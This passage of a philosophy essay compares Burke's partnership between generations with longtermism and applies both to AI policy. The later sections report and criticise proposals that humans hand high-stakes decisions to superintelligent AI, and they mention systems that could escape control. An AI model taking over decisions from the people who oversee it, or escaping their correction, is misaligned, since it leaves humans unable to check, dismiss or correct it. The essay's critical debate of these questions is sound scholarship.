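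Greaves, in *Scheffler, Samuel. Why Worry About Future Generations?*, objects that Scheffler mostly describes the fact that people do care about future generations. This leaves the question of why anyone should love humanity, which is hardly easier to answer. She suspects that people love humanity partly because they recognise that future people matter, in which case Scheffler's reasons depend on the account he wanted to improve on. Meijers and Wolters think that other considerations would easily override Scheffler's reasons because he presents them as non-moral. They suggest strengthening these reasons by arguing that, if the living cannot lead meaningful lives without successors, they may owe it to one another to protect the future. This is close to Thompson's argument about interests that outlast a life, and it avoids the non-identity problem because the living owe this duty to people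 who already exist.

### Four cases

The different grounds lead to different decisions in at least four cases.

Suppose a government could take a gamble with an even chance of ending humanity and an even chance of making its future population ten times as large. If 10^14 people would otherwise live in the future, the gamble raises the expected number to 5 × 10^14, so anyone who simply maximises expected well-being should take it. On Burke's view, the government may not take it, however large the prize, because each generation is only a tenant of civilisation and has no right to gamble it away. Cohen's bias also favours refusing, though he did not make it absolute.

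Longtermists can also reject drastic actions meant to benefit the future. Greaves and MacAskill note that aversion to risk strengthens the case for preventing catastrophes, and they treat the most serious moral constraints as close to absolute. They argue that the French Revolution's long-term benefits, if it had any, would not justify the guillotine, partly because France could have become a liberal democracy without the Terror. Burke published the *Reflections* nearly three years before the Terror began, and he objected to the demolition of France's institutions.

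A risk-averse longtermist might still accept the gamble at better odds, but Burke's tenant would refuse it whatever the odds. However appealing that firmness is, a tenant can't refuse every risk, because even lighting a stove could burn down the house. Every generation runs some risk of ruin, and Burke gave no way to decide how much is too much.

Very small probabilities are a problem for longtermists in particular, because they multiply the number of lives at stake by the chance of saving them. Burke's duty doesn't require this calculation. Greaves and MacAskill imagine a choice between saving a thousand lives for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The second option saves a thousand times as many lives in expectation but will almost certainly save nobody. They consider this problem one of the most likely ways for their argument to fail, though they tentatively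 think the argument survives.

If extra happy lives make the world better, there is some reason to create more people, since doubling the future population would roughly double the future's value. Many philosophers reject that premise. Greaves and MacAskill point out that longtermism doesn't depend entirely on it, because people can also improve the lives of those who will exist anyway, for instance by preventing a permanent tyranny. Burke's partnership requires future generations, but no particular number of people. Meijers and Wolters think that on Scheffler's view, too, it may not matter how many people there are, as long as they flourish.

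Suppose everyone alive freely chose to have no children. Schmidt and Barrett find it hard to see to whom this would be unjust, since no future people would exist to complain. On Burke's view, the living would have abandoned work that the dead left in their care. This gives a reason to condemn even a peaceful, voluntary extinction without supposing that anyone has a right to be born. It does not imply that any particular couple owes their ancestors a child.

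In *Longtermism and its Limits* (2025), on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association), Jordan Walters asks what could justify spending money on the dead while humanity is in danger. An average American funeral costs between $7,000 and $12,000, and the industry takes in more than $39 billion a year. Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate for AI safety is 100 lives saved per $100, so the price of a $10,000 funeral could instead save 10,000 lives in expectation. Walters imagines an "indifference pill" that would end grief and all attachment to the past, leaving people free to care about the future. He expects most people to refuse it, but admits that this is only an appeal to intuition.

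The same arithmetic counts against spending on restaurant meals and holidays. Memorials are a special case only if the living owe them to the dead, as Thompson's argument suggests they sometimes do. Greaves and MacAskill think that "comparatively minor" personal freedoms give way when the stakes are very high, as luxuries do in wartime, but an obligation to the dead is harder to set aside than a luxury. But a plain burial might meet that obligation, and ancestors who wanted their work to last would also have reason to prefer its survival to a grand tomb.

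Longtermists count all people equally, so their view readily covers a threat to the whole species. The partnership that Burke and Dees describe is national. Extinction would end every nation's partnership, so each nation has its own reason to prevent it, but each could hope that the others would do the work. Burke did call each state's contract a clause in a larger one, in a line that Aschenbrenner quotes at the head of his essay, but that larger contract depends on God.

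Ord's version of the partnership includes all of humanity, which better reflects where people's inheritance came from. An English farmer of 1790 could keep accounts in numerals that came from India and eat potatoes that people in the Andes had first grown. If people owe something for what they inherited, they owe much of it to foreigners.

### Can inherited attachments be trusted?

Longtermists can reply that people inherit prejudices along with everything else. Loyalty to ancestors has led people to defend slavery and to ignore the descendants of strangers, and equal concern for everyone corrects both errors. The reply is sound but limited. Having an attachment does not show that it is justified, and Dees had to bring in a separate moral standard to choose between American traditions.

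Equal concern does not prevent every error, though. The medieval Christian who forced strangers to convert for the sake of their souls cared about them but was wrong about what was good for them. People who count everyone's good equally still have to decide what that good is, and a longtermist's ideas about it also come from a particular time and place. Aschenbrenner's advice to keep institutions open to correction is therefore as useful to Burkeans as to longtermists.

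### Does loyalty to ancestors move people to act?

Even critics of Scheffler grant that his approach may motivate people. Greaves thinks that showing people they already care about the future is likely to have some success, and Meijers and Wolters suggest that the approach's power to motivate may be its main virtue. Burke went further, writing that people who never look back to their ancestors will not look forward to posterity.

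Hanne Watkins and Geoffrey Goodwin report the most direct test in *Reflecting on Sacrifices Made by Past Generations Increases a Sense of Obligation*. They ran five online experiments, each with between 200 and 500 Americans, according to UMass Amherst's *Asking if behavior can be changed on climate crisis*. Some participants wrote about sacrifices that earlier generations had made, and the others wrote about earlier generations' fashion choices. Those who wrote about sacrifices felt more grateful and reported a stronger obligation to future generations. But they were no more willing to pay higher taxes or make other sacrifices to help future generations deal with climate change, except for a small effect that appeared only when Watkins and Goodwin pooled all five experiments. Watkins advised anyone who wanted action on the climate to try something else.

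Thinking about past generations did not even reliably make people feel more obliged to future ones. BPS Research Digest's *Thinking about past generations could help us tackle climate change* (2019) reports that in the last experiment, on sacrifices during the Second World War, participants felt more grateful and less worthy but not significantly more obliged to the future.

Thinking about one's own legacy may work better. *Study reveals the power of reflecting upon legacy* (2023) describes four studies with nearly 3,700 participants, in which this reflection had a small to medium effect on giving. But thinking about what one will leave behind is different from loyalty to those who came before. There is also little sign that conservatives need a separate appeal. Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2024) cite early findings that concern for future generations is widespread and has little or no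 connection with political identity.

None of these experiments compared an appeal to ancestors with the longtermist argument, so they cannot show which motivates people better. They give modest support to the idea that remembering past sacrifices makes people feel obliged, but very little to the idea that it makes them act.

Self-interest may be a stronger reason to protect the future than either Burke's partnership or longtermism. In the *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), an online discussion, MacAskill agreed that preventing extinction will attract a broader coalition than other longtermist aims. He noted that the US government values a reduction in its citizens' risk of death at about $10 million per life saved. At that rate, cutting everyone's risk by one in 10,000 is worth $1,000 a person, or roughly $340 billion nationwide, counting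 only the benefit to people alive now.

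## What does the partnership imply for advanced AI?

Conservatives who write about artificial intelligence have drawn at least three incompatible policies from Burke or from similar ideas about inheritance. Some want to stop development before anyone builds superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at virtually all intellectual tasks. Others would build advanced AI under inherited principles. A third group would let the technology spread, then pass laws once harms appear.

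### Ban, build or wait

An essay in Compact, an American political magazine, notes that a socialist senator, Bernie Sanders, rather than a conservative, has proposed a pause on AI development and a permanent ban on superintelligence, and describes the instincts behind the proposal as conservative. The essay defines conservatism as a preference for "the devil you know" and quotes Burke's warning against rashly engaging in "perilous adventures".

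Gregory Conti, who teaches political philosophy, made a fuller case in Compact in July 2026. He quotes Burke's warning about the flies of a summer and thinks AI is about to fulfil it. He argues that young people cannot tell whether their preparations for life will be useful, and that their elders doubt they have any advice worth giving. He compares society to a home, which can gain a new wing, roof and kitchen over the decades but cannot survive being burned down overnight and replaced. He wants to end the pursuit of superintelligence and limit the spread of AI that mimics human personality and conversation.

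The comparison fits Burke's distinction between reform and waste. Burke wrongly predicted that learning would decay in France, but Conti has better reason to worry, because French chemists still had to know chemistry after 1789, whereas AI may leave people with little need to learn such things.

Conti also treats Americans' dislike of AI as a "largely inarticulate intuition" that it threatens a free society. Compact's *AI and the Crisis of 'Classical Liberalism'* describes how an AI ethics council at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, similarly cites the bioethicist Leon Kass's "wisdom of repugnance", the idea that gut reactions are a worthy starting point for ethical reflection. Such reactions resemble Burke's latent wisdom but lack the generations of use that made him trust old customs. Nobody has inherited a custom for living with AI, so the dislike may reflect older experience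 or mere unfamiliarity.

In *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (2025), the psychology professor Geoffrey Miller also wants a worldwide halt to superintelligence, but he never names Burke. He praised his audience as people who "respect our ancestors, cherish our descendants". He told them that superintelligence would ruin survival, education, work, marriage and religion, and put the chance that it would doom humanity at well over 50 per cent.

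Extinction is clearly waste in Burke's sense. The other four harms are harder to classify, because education, work, marriage and religion change in every generation. Miller's prediction about work comes closest to waste. He expects permanent unemployment for everyone, with families living on welfare that AI companies fund for as long as they are willing. Descendants in that position could not earn their way back to independence. Miller does accept narrower AI and advises a company that uses it to match people who want marriage and children.

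The American Mind's *A Conservative Approach to AGI* recommends stewardship instead of a ban. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match or surpass people at any task. The essay's first principle is subsidiarity, the idea that a larger organisation should do nothing that a smaller one can do. American states would therefore experiment with AI policy, while national and international bodies would deal with existential risks. The second principle is to build liberty, dignity and the consent of the governed into AI systems. The third is responsibility between generations, and here the essay quotes Burke's sentence on partnership. The essay accepts that this responsibility could mean not building some capabilities, especially any that might escape human control.

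If superintelligence is such a capability, stewardship also means not building it, and the disagreement with Conti is mostly about weaker systems. The second principle is open to Paine's objection to binding posterity. People who build liberty and dignity into machines that their descendants depend on also fix in place their own generation's understanding of those words. Burke's principle of improvement would require that the descendants be able to amend that understanding.

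In *Society is Not Software*, Brad Littlejohn describes an unnamed senior government adviser who defended waiting to regulate AI. The adviser argued that nobody can know in advance what needs regulating, so government should let AI spread, watch for problems such as chatbots that coach people towards suicide, and then legislate against those harms. He called this "epistemic humility" and a kind of Burkean conservatism.

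Burke offers some support for this, since he distrusted abstract schemes and wanted reformers to change only the part at fault. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, defends reactive government on democratic grounds instead. He told Robert Wiblin in a December 2025 interview that the people are supposed to have an impulse and the government is supposed to react to it.

Littlejohn replies that the adviser gets Burke nearly backward. Burke relied on experience that people already had, while the adviser would gain new experience by experimenting on them. Littlejohn therefore puts the burden of proof on the innovator. He also accuses the adviser of treating society like software, which programmers can easily patch, when mistakes in a society may be much harder to repair. Once children carry phones, for example, parents come to expect constant contact and resist school bans, and the companies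 that profit from the phones fight new laws.

Littlejohn is the better reader of Burke, but he does not settle who should judge whether an innovator has met the burden of proof. He doubts that federal officials hold more inherited wisdom than AI researchers do. Conti calls the plan to regulate later "not Burkean prudence, but technocratic hubris", partly because conservatives distrust regulators, but a ban also needs officials to define superintelligence and to detect and stop attempts to build it.

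### Could later generations undo the harm?

Waste means lasting damage, so under Burke's rule much depends on whether later people could repair the harm. If they could, waiting to regulate may be reasonable. For example, a company can withdraw a chatbot that gives dangerous advice, although that won't bring back anyone who died after following it. Waiting is much harder to defend for a system that could escape control, because by the time the harm appeared, it might be impossible to enforce a law against it.

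Some options lie between a ban and waiting. Littlejohn describes how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, restricted the release of Claude Mythos, a model that could find security flaws in seemingly any computer system. Selected businesses and government agencies got it first so that they could prepare their defences. This approach is close to Burke's idea of reform, since it acts on a known danger and repairs what people already depend on, but in this case it relied on one company's restraint.

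Ball feels the conflict between hope and caution himself. In a passage that Compact quotes, he calls the state a "tragic necessity" and imagines AI taking over enough of its core functions to make new kinds of civilisation possible. He is "intrigued" as a classical liberal but "fearful" as a conservative who distrusts "top-down projects to remake the world". He later compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, which he said remade the world for the better, although most people did not choose it and a reasonable person at the time might have opposed it. He makes the argument without citing Burke.

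The comparison supports his fear more than his hope. The Industrial Revolution took decades, and legislatures could still correct its harms, for instance by restricting child labour. An AI that had taken over the core functions of the state would also control the means of correcting the harms it caused.

Refusing AI could also fail descendants. Burke called society a partnership "in all science", and a generation that gave up a technology capable of curing inherited diseases would pass on suffering it could have prevented. A partner has a duty to contribute, which goes beyond a tenant's duty not to damage the property.

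Still, a generation that pauses AI development can leave its successors free to resume it, a freedom they would not have if it lost control of the technology. But the delay is permanent for people who die waiting for a cure. These considerations favour a pause with regular review, and the use of narrower AI in medicine, over Sanders's permanent ban. A generation that imposed a permanent ban would also be claiming the authority over the unborn that Paine denied, unless later generations could repeal it.

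However, a pause has to work. In his 2020 Future of Life Institute interview, Ord advised against trying to slow technology. He feared that if one country held back, others would pull ahead, and that by calling for a slowdown, the few people concerned about the long-term future would alienate those they needed to persuade. He preferred to improve humanity's collective wisdom. Miller replies to the worry about rivals that the United States and China are racing toward the same disaster, so neither would gain by breaking an agreement to stop. That holds only if both governments share his view of the danger, because one that expected to control its own superintelligence would still be tempted to cheat.

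### Could AI be an heir?

Ord told the Future of Life Institute that his book is sometimes about "humanity or our rightful heirs", and that people might create digital beings to replace themselves. He would count them as heirs if they could fulfil humanity's potential, but not if they had very little value. In the good case, he compared humanity to a caterpillar that should become a butterfly. He wanted to let future generations decide whether to make this change, and warned that a catastrophic choice would be another existential risk.

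Ord would choose humanity's heirs by what they could achieve. Burke's comparison with an entail rules this out, because an entail exists partly to stop the present holder from choosing the heir. A woman who left an entailed family farm to a stranger because the stranger was a better farmer would defeat the entail, even if the harvests were good.

The partnership passage is less strict. If the partnership binds people because of its purposes, as Canavan argues, digital beings able to advance science, art and virtue might have a place in it. But on Canavan's reading those purposes include the full development of human nature, so adding digital partners would not justify removing the human ones. If digital beings could suffer, their makers might also owe them care, as parents owe it to their children.

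### Handing over decisions

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that people should eventually let AIs make most high-stakes decisions. He bases this on the expected benefits and doesn't draw on Burke. He argues that AIs could become more virtuous, better at reasoning and faster than people. Nearly all past societies committed grave moral errors, so the present one probably does too, and AIs that revise their values in response to moral argument would be more likely to notice these errors.

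The essay, which the blogger wrote as a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought, sets conditions for the handover. There should be strong evidence that the AIs have no hidden motives. The AIs should be good at philosophy, have consistent preferences and remain willing to change their values. They should also be far more intelligent than people, and should first have proved themselves on less important decisions, such as those involved in running a company.

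Bentham's Bulldog expects the objection that this would disenfranchise humans, and replies that voters already hand power to representatives, and each generation hands it to the next. People might keep control of the solar system while AIs governed more distant space. Digital minds might outnumber humans by about a quadrillion to one, in which case excluding them from power would disenfranchise far more beings.

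Burke remarked that a king may abdicate for himself but not for the monarchy. By the same reasoning, people might let an AI make decisions for them, but they would have no right to surrender their descendants' power to decide. A trustee can take expert advice and employ a steward, provided the trustee can check the steward's work and dismiss him.

Neither of the essay's comparisons meets that condition. Voters can remove their representatives, but humans could not outvote a vastly larger population of digital minds. Old people give up power when they die, and their grandchildren take their place. After a handover to AI, humans would go on having children, but those children would never hold power. Requiring AIs to stay open to changing their values does not ensure that people could replace them as decision-makers.

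Someone who cares only about the quality of decisions will not be persuaded by this, especially if human rule would leave huge numbers of digital minds to suffer. But Burke worried that nobody could punish a self-governing people, and the same would be true of a superintelligent ruler. Its subjects would have no remedy if the tests of its virtue had missed a flaw.

The handover became a public dispute among AI companies in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported in Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and often should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters reason that once AI can cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to give it control becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare this refusal to insisting on human drivers after self-driving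 cars have proved safer. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, rejected a "handover" of society, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will. He said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report. Mills quotes earlier remarks in which Amodei said he wanted to turn safety-critical decisions over to AI, but also expected many cases where people should stay in charge even if they decided less well.

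Amodei's distinction resembles the difference between employing a steward and abdicating, and it becomes difficult to maintain as people delegate more tasks. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that within five to twenty years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. They would then be like a trustee who still signs every decision but has lost control of the estate because the trustee cannot understand its accounts.

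Ball, who now works at OpenAI, attacked the expectation of a handover in a Harvard lecture that he adapted as *The Silent Consensus* (2026). He said that people in the industry share this expectation because they think a handover is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes someone at a large AI laboratory who does not want humanity to lose control but sees no other option after superintelligence, "which we cannot stop at this point".

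Burke accepted necessity as an excuse for breaking the social contract when that necessity is "not chosen but chooses". But people who are building superintelligence are choosing to build it. The most any one company can say in its defense is that its rivals would build it anyway.

### Customs as a record of corrected errors

AI could also erode an inheritance while people remained in charge, if its makers taught it a poor version of what people value. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (Takahashi, 2026) brings Burke into the theory of AI alignment, which studies how to make AI systems pursue suitable aims. In this account, people keep a compressed picture of the world, with only enough information to predict or act on whatever they are tracking, and notice an error when events differ from that picture. Since people track different things, they notice different errors.

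Takahashi reads Burke's customs as an "error-correction history". Earlier generations found out what went wrong and adjusted their practices, and their successors inherit the corrections without being able to explain them. On this reading, the French revolutionaries relied on explicit theories developed over too short a time to account for slow damage, such as the loss of trust between generations.

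But customs record only the errors that past generations noticed. They may miss harms to new groups or from new kinds of work. A tradition may even have lasted because it kept some complaints out of sight, as when people inherited inequality as a "natural order". Takahashi therefore asks which errors a tradition records and which it hides. This question is useful for examining an unjust inheritance, though it leaves open what counts as an error.

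Common alignment methods train a model to give the answers people prefer. Takahashi objects that a system that learns only from what people can express may erase what they know but cannot say, which would include Burke's latent wisdom. Language models also learn from vast amounts of ordinary writing, so they may pick up some unstated customs. But much of that writing repeats other writing, and as Vermeule's paradox shows, repetition is weak evidence that a custom is wise.

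Takahashi wants AI to translate between people's different pictures of the world and to show what each translation loses. The proposed measure of that loss is ΔI = I(T; Y) − I(T′; Y), where Y is what the original picture tracks, T is that picture, T′ is its translation, and I is how much information one variable gives about another. Suppose a fishing village keeps its boats ashore during exactly the weeks when the fish breed. If the fish breed in half the weeks of the season, the custom carries one bit of information about whether they are breeding in a given week. An AI system that records only that the villagers value rest loses that bit.

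But someone can calculate that loss only if they already know that the custom tracks breeding, and Burke's argument was about customs whose followers may not know the reason for them. Takahashi offers the equation only as a guide and leaves the statistical details to later research. As a specification for AI, the theory mostly redescribes Burke. It also gives neither tradition nor innovation priority, so it would not tell an AI system what to do when the two conflict.

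Takahashi's institutional advice is more usable. Takahashi opposes imposing a single way of reasoning on society, even an accurate one, and recommends courts, elections and correctable records to keep errors from becoming irreversible. A designer could, for example, have an AI system propose a limited, reversible trial before it recommends abolishing the village's custom. Burke's own advice on reform would support the same trial without needing the equation.
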